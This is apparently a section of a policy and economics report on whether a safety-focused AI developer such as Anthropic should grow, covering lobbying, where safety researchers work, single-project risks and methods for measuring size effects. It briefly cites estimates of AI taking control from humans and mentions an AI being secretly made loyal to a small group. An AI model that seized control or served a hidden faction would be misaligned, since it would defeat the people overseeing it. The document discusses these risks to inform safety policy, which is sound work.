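One defence of a large safety-focused developer is that an extra competitor matters less when several are already racing. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and Meta would still compete, and many of its researchers would probably go to work for them. This is a good argument against closing Anthropic now, but a much weaker one for having founded it in 2021, when fewer companies were trying to build very large models. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, posting as So8res, is unsure whether it can be right to join the race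 to run it more safely, but he has no doubt that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary.

### Safety experts as lobbyists

A safety expert employed by a developer may start to recommend rules that suit the developer without noticing that their own views have changed. Officials may also trust the expert more than an ordinary lobbyist. In October 2026, critics pointed to a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic as a possible example. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considered the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, on which it was based. He thought it was not clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

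Anthropic has also asked for rules that could hurt it. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for giving the government legal power to block dangerous models, with fines based on a company's worldwide revenue. A company concerned only with profit would be unlikely to propose this, unless it expected the law to hurt its competitors more or never to pass. Anthropic has also given $40 million to a group that favours regulation. Williams and Freund still think it should do more, because if one company cannot realistically pause alone, by Anthropic's own logic only regulation can solve the problem.

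This dispute matters because better policy could greatly reduce the risk from AI. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of the chance that AI takes control from humans. He puts it at about 45% if the world continues roughly as now, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures, and about 7% under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. These are tentative personal judgements. If they are right, a developer that changed the chance of such an agreement by one percentage point, up or down, would change the risk by about 0.38 points in the opposite direction.

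### Whether independent criticism weakens

As a developer employs more of a field's experts, fewer people outside it are both able and willing to criticise it. Employees have colleagues to consider, and former employees may still own shares. Zarkesh says his opinion of Anthropic changed after hundreds of conversations with people outside it, and that few others have had this experience because so few people leave.

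Yet criticism of Anthropic grew louder as it became larger. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, was among the protesters at its headquarters. Much of this criticism came from people who had worked at AI developers, so hiring experts does not permanently stop them from speaking out. It may still delay their criticism, and a warning about a particular model is far more useful before the model is released.

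### Concentrating safety researchers or spreading them out

Mark Xu argued in *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* that more safety researchers should choose Google DeepMind. DeepMind had plenty of talent and owned its computers, so it might build the most capable models, whereas Anthropic rented computers from companies that could become competitors. Anthropic was also a more pleasant place for safety researchers to work, and Xu suspected that this drew more of them there than was best for the world. Some had apparently joined without considering DeepMind.

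Others replied that safety researchers may achieve more together, because they learn from each other and give each other better feedback. A simple formula captures the disagreement:

research output ∝ (number of researchers)^β

If a team's output is proportional to its size raised to the power β, and β is 1.2, splitting 100 researchers into two equal teams lowers their total output by about 13%. If β is 0.8, because people in a large team begin to duplicate each other's work, the same split raises total output by about 15%. Nobody has measured β for safety research, and it may depend on how much the teams publish, since two teams that share their results lose less by being apart.

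Where safety researchers work matters as well as how much research they produce, because a discovery at one developer does not protect the public from another that ignores it. Suppose two developers could each cause a catastrophe. If all the safety researchers work at one of them, the chances are 2% there and 20% at the other, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 22%. If splitting the researchers between the two makes the chance 8% at each, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to about 15%. Concentrating them is better if one developer is much more likely than the other to build a dangerous system first, or if a handful of researchers at the other would achieve nothing.

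Several people who answered Xu thought they would achieve very little at DeepMind. One said it was much larger and more bureaucratic, and so a lot harder to influence. Another hoped to make Anthropic the one really good frontier developer and did not think the same was possible at DeepMind. If a researcher had a 2% chance of changing an important decision at Anthropic and a 0.5% chance at DeepMind, the DeepMind job would offer more influence only if DeepMind's decisions mattered more than four times as much.

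Later events give the sceptics some support. Alex Turner, whom Xu had named as a member of DeepMind's new safety team near San Francisco, resigned over Google's Pentagon agreement. By then DeepMind had also fallen behind several rivals, so it was a less obvious place to find the most capable models. But one resignation does not prove that the team had no influence, and its members could still publish research that helped everyone.

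Another argument against growth is that one person has less influence in a larger organisation. As Anthropic grows, each safety researcher would therefore have less influence over the company, even if the company gains more influence over the world. Former staff told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew, and Vendrov describes it as a massive organisation with many silos and secrets.

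Xu thought the choice between Anthropic and DeepMind mattered less than the choice between working for a developer and working outside one. He warned that after an AI disaster, the public might see anyone who had worked for a developer as corrupted. A reader objected that Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Beth Barnes had all moved successfully from developers to non-profits or government. Xu answered that he was talking about how public opinion might change in the future, which their careers so far cannot rule out.

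### One project or several

Davidson and Hadshar consider an extreme form of concentration, in which Western countries combine all their work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) into a single project. Companies would no longer have to race each other, though teams inside the project still might. Davidson and Hadshar think a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain.

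Much of the concern about having a single AI project is that wrongdoing would be harder to expose. When there are several projects, each has experts who understand the technology and would gain from revealing a competitor's misconduct. If there were only one, fewer outsiders would know enough to notice, for example, that somebody had secretly made the AI loyal to a small group. A researcher who resigned in protest would also have no rival project to join, which would give the project monopsony power over its staff and make threats to leave much less convincing.

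A single project would also be closer to the government, because the president could pay far more attention to one project than to each of five. The project and the government would become less able to restrain each other. The project's designers could forbid it to lobby or buy political advertising, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that such rules would last, since a very powerful project might ignore them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep offering customers something better.

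The argument about a single project applies only partly to a company that grows while its rivals survive. Anthropic could double in size without removing anyone able to criticise it. It would resemble a single project more closely if it hired most of the experts its rivals and regulators need, even if those rivals stayed in business.

### Observations that would favour each side

The case for growth would be much stronger if Anthropic delayed a profitable model for safety reasons and kept its researchers and customers even though a competitor released a similar one. It would also be stronger if rivals adopted an expensive safeguard soon after Anthropic did, before any government asked for it. The best political evidence would be a law that let officials block models and passed because of Anthropic's support, especially if it cost Anthropic more than its competitors.

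The critics would have a better case if Anthropic released a model after reporting that its risks were unacceptable, or if the founders and employees dissolved the trust during a dispute over safety. If rivals dropped their own promises and cited Anthropic's example, that would show that its influence can make matters worse. So would a federal law that Anthropic helped write and that replaced strong state rules with weaker ones.

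Either of two possible findings would suggest that size makes little difference. If officials and companies adopted proposals from METR or university researchers as often as Anthropic's, a safety group could have much of the same influence without building frontier models. If they adopted proposals only from developers, but adopted those of small developers as often as those of large ones, a safety-focused company would need a leading model but could stop growing once it could afford one.

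## What evidence would measure the effects

The ideal experiment on the effects of size would double the size of some developers, chosen at random, leave the others unchanged, and compare how many researchers each group hired and how often officials did what it asked. Because nobody can run that experiment, economists look for events that change a company's size, or its employees' freedom to leave, for reasons unrelated to how good the company is. They have found such events in the labour laws of Michigan and Hawaii and in the careers of US senators.

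### Why the effects are hard to isolate

There are very few frontier developers. Li and colleagues used 3,329 firms to estimate how a firm's place in the hiring network relates to its value, but a study of frontier developers might have five. Suppose one of the five receives a large sum of money and its hiring then rises more than anyone else's. Even if the money made no difference, there was a one in five chance that this developer would have the largest rise. Researchers usually want the chance of such a coincidence to be no more than one in 20. A single event could not meet that standard, but two separate events could, since the chance of a coincidence in both would be one in 25.

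Size and technical lead also tend to rise together. Suppose large developers with leading models each hire 60 researchers a year, and small developers with weaker models each hire 20. The gap of 40 could come from size, from the models or from both. A large developer with weaker models would help separate the two effects. If it hired 50, size would account for 30 of the gap and the models for 10, assuming the effects add up. By its own account, Meta was such a developer until 2026, but a single company may be unusual in other ways.

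Companies spend most on lobbying where they expect unfavourable outcomes, which can make effective lobbying look useless. Suppose a developer opposes some popular bills, which each have an 80% chance of passing, and some unpopular ones, which each have a 20% chance. It lobbies only against the popular bills and lowers their chance to 60%. The bills it lobbied against then pass three times as often as the ones it ignored, even though its lobbying worked.

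### What job offers reveal

Records of job moves leave out the offers people turned down. If a researcher leaves Google for Anthropic, the move alone does not show whether OpenAI offered more money or whether Anthropic made the only offer. The best data would list every offer a researcher received, the pay in each, and which one they accepted.

*Bidding for Talent* (Roussille and Scuderi, 2026) uses evidence close to this for ordinary technology workers. Its records come from Hired.com, a recruitment website where companies apply to candidates. A company names a salary when it asks for an interview, and the candidate accepts or refuses. Candidates cannot apply for jobs, so the records contain every option they had on the site. The average candidate was a software engineer in San Francisco with about 11 years' experience who expected to earn $139,000.

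Roussille and Scuderi ranked a company higher if candidates accepted its requests while refusing those of other highly ranked companies. Because the records include pay, they could separate salary from everything else that makes a job attractive, such as interesting work. The average candidate would give up 12.3% of the salary they had asked for to join a company that was one standard deviation better in these other respects. Candidates' valuations of the same company also differed, by about 14% of salary. The more attractive companies tended to pay more too, so comparing pay alone would understate their advantage.

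The records also allow an estimate of monopsony power. In the model that fitted best, companies offered on average 19.5% less than a worker would add to revenue, which corresponds to an ε of about 4 in the textbook formula. Models in which companies react to each other's offers put the gap at 26.6% but fitted less well. Frontier developers react to each other, as OpenAI did when Meta raised its offers in 2025, so the model that best fits ordinary engineers may not suit famous researchers.

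To measure the appeal of size, researchers could study people who had offers from two developers with similar models but different headcounts. If half of them chose the larger developer when the pay was equal, size would have no appeal. If the larger developer had to pay 20% more before half of them chose it, its size would be a handicap worth 20% of pay. With 100 such choices, the share choosing the larger developer would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, and with 1,000 by about three. A larger developer can also afford to make more offers, an advantage that even perfect data on these choices would not measure.

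Where nobody has recorded job offers, workers' moves between employers can still be useful evidence after corrections for headcount and growth. *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference* (Sorkin, 2017) made such corrections for about half a million American employers, using the pay records they file for unemployment insurance. It adjusted for each employer's headcount and estimated how many offers each made from the number of people it hired who had no job. It also gave less weight to moves from shrinking employers when unusually many colleagues left at the same time, because these people had probably lost their jobs.

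Sorkin found that about 40% of moves between employers were to a lower-paying one, but attributed only two-fifths of these moves to better conditions at the new employer, and the rest to layoffs and personal circumstances. A researcher's decision to take a pay cut to join a small AI company is therefore weak evidence that small companies are more attractive.

Few AI researchers are out of work, so the number of new PhD graduates a developer hires would be a better guide to how many offers it makes than the number of unemployed researchers it hires. Suppose two developers have equal headcounts, and one hires 40 new graduates a year while the other hires 10. If 20 people move from the second to the first and five move the other way, that 4 to 1 ratio is what we would expect from the difference in offers.

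### A difference-in-differences example

People's job choices and moves can show which developers they prefer, but not what would happen if one of those developers grew. To estimate the effect of growth, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change at one organisation with the change at similar ones over the same period.

After a developer completes a large funding round, researchers could track its hires from a fixed pool of people, such as everyone who published at the main AI conferences in the previous year. Fixing the pool keeps growth in the field from looking like a gain for the developer.

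| Hires per quarter from the pool | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with new funding | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| Comparable developers without it (average) | 10 | 15 | +5 |

estimated effect = (30 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 15 hires per quarter

Hiring at the comparable developers rose by five without new funding, so the method assumes that the funded developer's hiring would also have risen by five without the funding. Researchers can partly check this assumption by looking at earlier quarters. If the funded developer's hiring was already growing faster than the others', the assumption is probably wrong.

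A successful model release in the same quarter would distort the estimate. Researchers like to work on leading models, so the release might have attracted 12 of the extra recruits without any new money. The funding would then have added only three, but the numbers in the table would be the same. This is likely to happen often, because investors are most eager to fund a developer whose models are doing well. Data from a developer that released an equally good model without raising money would help to separate the effect of the release from that of the funding. If its hires rose from 10 to 27, 12 more than at the comparable developers, analysts could subtract those 12 from the original estimate.

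The fixed pool creates another problem, since somebody who joins the funded developer cannot also join a rival. Suppose the funded developer and four comparable rivals would each have hired 18 people without the funding round, and the round drew three recruits away from each rival. The funded developer then hired 30 people and each rival hired 15. The true effect is 12 hires, but the method gives 15 because the funding also reduced the rivals' hiring. Developers in another country might recruit from a different pool and so avoid this problem, but they would be less similar in other ways.

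### Events with outside causes

Funding rounds are a weak test of the effects of size, even when they don't coincide with a model release, because investors choose developers they expect to grow. A better test would use an event whose cause is unrelated to the developer's prospects.

Share sales can help measure how a company's growth affects staff departures. After a company lists its shares, employees usually have to wait about six months before they can sell, and the company sets the date before anyone knows who will have the best model by then. Researchers could compare how departures from Anthropic change once its staff can sell with how departures from OpenAI change over the same months. Staff who know the date may put off leaving until it arrives, so the comparison would have to cover several months on each side. It would measure the effect of employees' wealth, which is only one consequence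 of a company's growth.

A slump in advertising would help show how much Alphabet's and Meta's wealth helps them hire AI staff. Both would have less money for reasons unrelated to AI, while Anthropic would lose little directly. If their AI hiring then fell behind Anthropic's, the lost revenue would be a likely explanation, although a recession could also make investors less willing to fund Anthropic. The loss would have to be large. Meta's $9.89 billion settlement over teenagers' mental health was unrelated to its models, but it cost less than a month of capital spending, so any effect on hiring would be too small to detect.

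### Michigan's accidental experiment

Changes in non-compete law affect how easily people can leave an employer without making the employer any better. Michigan banned non-compete clauses in 1905 and repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of a wider antitrust reform in March 1985. A Michigan lawyer recalled that the change came "really out of the blue", and more than 20 pages of legislative analysis did not mention non-competes.

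Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors from Michigan and ten other states that did not enforce noncompete clauses. They counted a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. After Michigan repealed its ban on enforcing the clauses, inventors there became less likely to move than inventors in the other states. The 2008 working paper put the fall at 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry, but Marx and Fleming later gave a figure of 8.1% in *Non-compete Agreements*. The evidence that enforcement reduced moves is therefore much stronger than the evidence on the size of the reduction.

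Job moves in Michigan fell only relative to the other states, where people were changing jobs increasingly often, so comparing Michigan before and after 1985 would have missed the effect. The car industry could not explain the result, because its inventors became more mobile during the period.

Specialists were more affected than other inventors. In the working paper, the rate of moving fell by a further 12.4% for inventors whose patents were one standard deviation more concentrated in a single technology. A programmer can usually find work outside the employer's industry, but most jobs that suit a specialist are at competitors. AI researchers who know how to carry out very large training runs are more like the specialists.

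Inventors who changed jobs after enforcement of non-competes began were also considerably more likely to join larger firms, according to Marx and Fleming. They suggest that the cost of lawsuits is one reason, since a $500,000 case is minor for a multinational but could use up much of a start-up's money. If the same is true in AI, non-competes help large developers keep their own staff and recruit from other firms.

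Non-competes can push people out of an industry even when employers do not sue. Marx interviewed 52 people who held patents in speech recognition. A quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left the industry, even though no former employer had sued them.

Patents are an imperfect record of careers. They miss people who never patent, and they do not show exactly when someone changed employers or whether they chose to leave. Research papers have the same weakness in AI, and it is getting worse as developers publish less. A researcher who joins a secretive developer may disappear from the data.

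*Do Non-Compete Covenants Influence State Startup Activity?* (Carlino, 2021) used the same event to study new businesses between 1977 and 2013, and found little support for the common view that enforcing non-competes holds them back. Non-competes can evidently reduce workers' mobility without clearly affecting the number of start-ups.

### Hawaii's ban

Hawaii did the opposite of Michigan and, from 1 July 2015, banned non-competes in new contracts at technology businesses. In *Locked In?*, Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022) found that the ban raised pay for newly hired technology workers by about 3% compared with other industries in Hawaii and about 7% compared with technology workers in other states. Their preferred estimate, 4.2%, combines both comparisons to remove changes that affected all of Hawaii or the whole technology industry. By the same method, average pay for all technology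 workers rose by only 0.7%, which is unsurprising because existing contracts did not change.

Before the ban, about 9.1% of Hawaii's technology workers left their employer each quarter. The ban raised this by about one percentage point, or 11%, though the effect weakened with time. The ban also raised new recruits' pay by about 5.5% in the first year but only 1.7% over the next nine months, so a study that stopped after a year would have exaggerated the lasting gain in pay.

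Only Hawaii had changed its law, so ordinary statistical tests could have made the result look more certain than it was. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis as if other states had passed the ban instead. They also compared Hawaii with a "synthetic" Hawaii, a weighted average of other states chosen to match it before 2015. The results held up in both checks. A study of five developers could use the same methods but would have far fewer possible comparisons.

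*The Effects of Noncompete Agreement Reforms* (Economic Innovation Group, 2023) points out that the Hawaiian law also banned clauses that stop people from recruiting their former colleagues, so some of the effect may have come from that. Such a ban would matter a great deal in AI, where researchers often leave in groups. In comments on a proposed federal ban on non-competes, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2023) objected that the Hawaiian law affected few people and that Michigan did not switch cleanly from one rule to the other. Michigan's legislature did revise the law in 1987 to require that non-competes be reasonable, but it did not restore the ban.

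Balasubramanian and colleagues also compared careers in 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement, technology workers had held about 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers in a state that did not enforce non-competes. The comparison covers far more people than the Hawaiian study, but states that enforce non-competes may differ from those that don't in other ways.

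Wang and colleagues have applied this approach to AI workers, using differences in state enforcement to check their estimates of how much companies gain by hiring these workers from one another. The check relies on moves that the law made easier or harder, which reduces the risk that the estimates reflect successful companies attracting more people.

If Britain banned non-compete clauses, researchers could compare departures among Google DeepMind's staff in London with those in California, where the clauses have been barred since the nineteenth century. Staff in both places work on the same models. If departures rose only in London, that would mean the clauses had been keeping people there, and that DeepMind's good retention record owed less to its appeal than it seemed to.

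### Draft laws, meetings and amendments

One possible test of political influence is to compare successive drafts of a law with what companies asked for. New York's RAISE Act would be a good case because it changed a lot between passage and the final agreement. Suppose a developer asked for 20 changes and got 12. If nine of the 12 copied California's SB 53, which New York's governor had her own reasons to follow, only three would be good evidence of the developer's influence. Researchers would then check whether anyone else had asked for those three.

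Officials may already have wanted what a developer requested, so a match between a request and a law does not prove influence, let alone capture. Tran and colleagues note that large computer analyses of public comments have found at best weak links between what people asked for and what final rules contained. To detect an effect of size, researchers could compare large and small developers that asked for equally costly changes. If lawmakers accepted 30% of requests from both groups, size would have given no advantage, even if large developers won more changes in total because they asked for more.

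Dates of meetings would add useful detail but could leave the cause of an amendment unclear. Suppose a senator meets a developer on 10 March and proposes a favourable amendment on 20 March. The developer may have persuaded the senator, or the senator may have arranged the meeting because the amendment was already under way. Meetings cancelled because of illness or a late vote would help distinguish these explanations. If senators proposed favourable amendments just as often after cancelled meetings as after those that took place, the meetings had little effect.

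### Legislators under threat

An election network can influence legislators by making them afraid, which its win rate cannot measure. Legislators who are about to retire provide a comparison, because they have no election to lose. Leading the Future announced its plans in August 2025. Suppose that in the year before, 12% of both groups sponsored a strict AI bill. In the year after, the share fell to 8% among legislators seeking re-election and rose to 14% among those retiring. The estimated effect of the threat would be:

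(8% − 12%) − (14% − 12%) = −6 percentage points

Retiring legislators may also lose interest in writing bills, which would hide some of the effect. Researchers could check for this by making the same comparison for bills on subjects the network ignores. They could also measure the gap in 2027. If fear of the network caused the gap, it should shrink after the industry's poor results in November 2026.

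Some legislators were in more danger than others, and White's *Election results* lists super PAC spending in each election race. But past spending is a poor measure of the threat, because a legislator who dropped a bill to avoid an attack would look the same in the data as one the network never needed to fight.

### When a lobbyist loses a contact

The best model for measuring political access is *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012), a study of lobbyists who used to work in Congress. Companies may hire such people for their contacts or for their knowledge of how Congress works. The study separated the two by looking at what happened when a lobbyist's former boss left office, since the lobbyist then lost the contact but kept the knowledge.

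Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used reports from American lobbying firms for every six months from 1998 to 2008. In simplified form, their model was:

log(revenue) = lobbyist's usual level + β × former bosses still in office + trend for the same party and chamber

The first term accounts for lasting differences between lobbyists, such as ability, and the last for changes that affect everyone with similar contacts, such as a party losing its majority. β (beta) therefore measures the value of one contact. To estimate it, the economists relied mainly on 88 lobbyists whose former boss left the Senate and 145 whose former boss left the House.

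When a senator left office, revenue fell by 24% for lobbyists who had been the senator's aides, or about $182,000 a year for a typical one. Their revenue had not been declining beforehand. It dropped within six months of the exit and was still about 20% lower three years later. For lobbyists who had been aides to House members, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

Lobbyists lost the most revenue when the politician they had worked for had served on a committee that controls taxes or spending. Revenue fell by 36% when a senator on the Finance Committee left office, by 31% for a senator on the Appropriations Committee, and by 35% for a House member on the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law. The economists detected no loss for lobbyists whose former bosses had served on none of the main budget committees. This is hard to explain if clients were paying only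 for expertise.

The study measures what clients pay for access, not whether they get better laws. Clients presumably expect something in return, but they may not get it. The study also leaves out lobbyists who work directly for one company, because the company's reports do not show how much each of them contributes.

The 2026 elections give researchers a chance to repeat the test with AI developers. Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, lost her seat in November. Researchers could identify developers whose lobbyists had worked for Collins and track their meetings and amendments after she leaves in January 2027. The best comparison group would be developers that rely on former aides to Republican senators who kept their seats, which would help separate the effect of her departure from the effect of Republicans losing their majority at the same time.

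This design could also test whether size protects a developer. If each lobbyist has a link to one former boss, losing one link removes a fifth of the links held by a developer with five lobbyists, but only 1% of those held by a developer with 100. If small developers then got far fewer meetings and large ones got as many as before, a large lobbying staff would have proved valuable. If neither group lost any meetings, officials were probably seeing them for some other reason, such as their technical knowledge.

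### What would count as a large effect

Earlier studies give a rough idea of how large these effects might be. Technology workers valued a one-standard-deviation difference in a company's appeal at 12.3% of pay. Lobbying reduced the Waxman-Markey climate bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points, but changed the average energy policy's chance by only 0.05 points. The thresholds below are judgements. Each comparison is between developers with equally good models.

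| Measurement | Large effect | Small effect | Practically none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay researchers would give up to join a developer twice the size | Over 10% | 1% to 10% | Under 1% |
| Rise in hires after an outside event doubles a developer's budget | Over 50% | 5% to 50% | Under 5% |
| Change in a bill's chance of passing when a developer twice the size lobbies on it | Over 10 points | 1 to 10 points | Under 1 point |
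| Fall in sponsorship of strict AI bills after a spending threat | Over 5 points | 1 to 5 points | Under 1 point |

An estimate near zero is evidence of no effect only if it is precise. If a study finds that doubling a developer's size changes a bill's chance of passing by zero, give or take 15 percentage points, the true effect could still be large. With so few developers, many studies would probably be this imprecise.

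Some results would point to a cause other than size. If large developers hired more people only in the quarters after a successful release, their technical lead would be the better explanation. If a small developer gained as much as a large one from the same percentage growth in revenue, growth would matter more than size.

### Records that would have to become available

Developers hold the most useful hiring data, including whom they made offers to, what they offered and who refused. Their recruiters often know about rival offers too. For a proper study, Alphabet and Meta would have to release these records separately for their AI divisions, along with headcounts and the dates when people joined and left. Competitors that share pay data directly risk breaking antitrust law, so an independent body would have to collect it and remove the names. The Federal Trade Commission could also demand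 the records, as it demanded information about partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies in 2024.

The US government already holds some of the relevant data. The pay records that Sorkin used cover almost all American employees, including those of private companies such as OpenAI. Akcigit and colleagues linked similar records to research papers up to 2021, and the Census Bureau could extend that work to 2026. However, the Bureau does not let researchers publish results that reveal confidential information about a particular company. A study of half a million employers can easily follow that rule, but it would be very restrictive for a study of five developers, so the Bureau might need the developers' consent.

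Congress could require companies to report how much they spent lobbying on each bill and which side they took, which current reports leave out. Legislatures could publish dated drafts with the letters they received about each one. Formal comments to federal agencies are not always public either, and Tran and colleagues had to request 146 of them under freedom-of-information law.

Records of meetings are even less complete. The European Commission publishes its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, but members of the US Congress do not have to publish theirs. Lists of meetings also leave out requests that officials refused. If a large developer had 50 meetings and a small one had five, the large one may have had better access, or it may have asked ten times as often.
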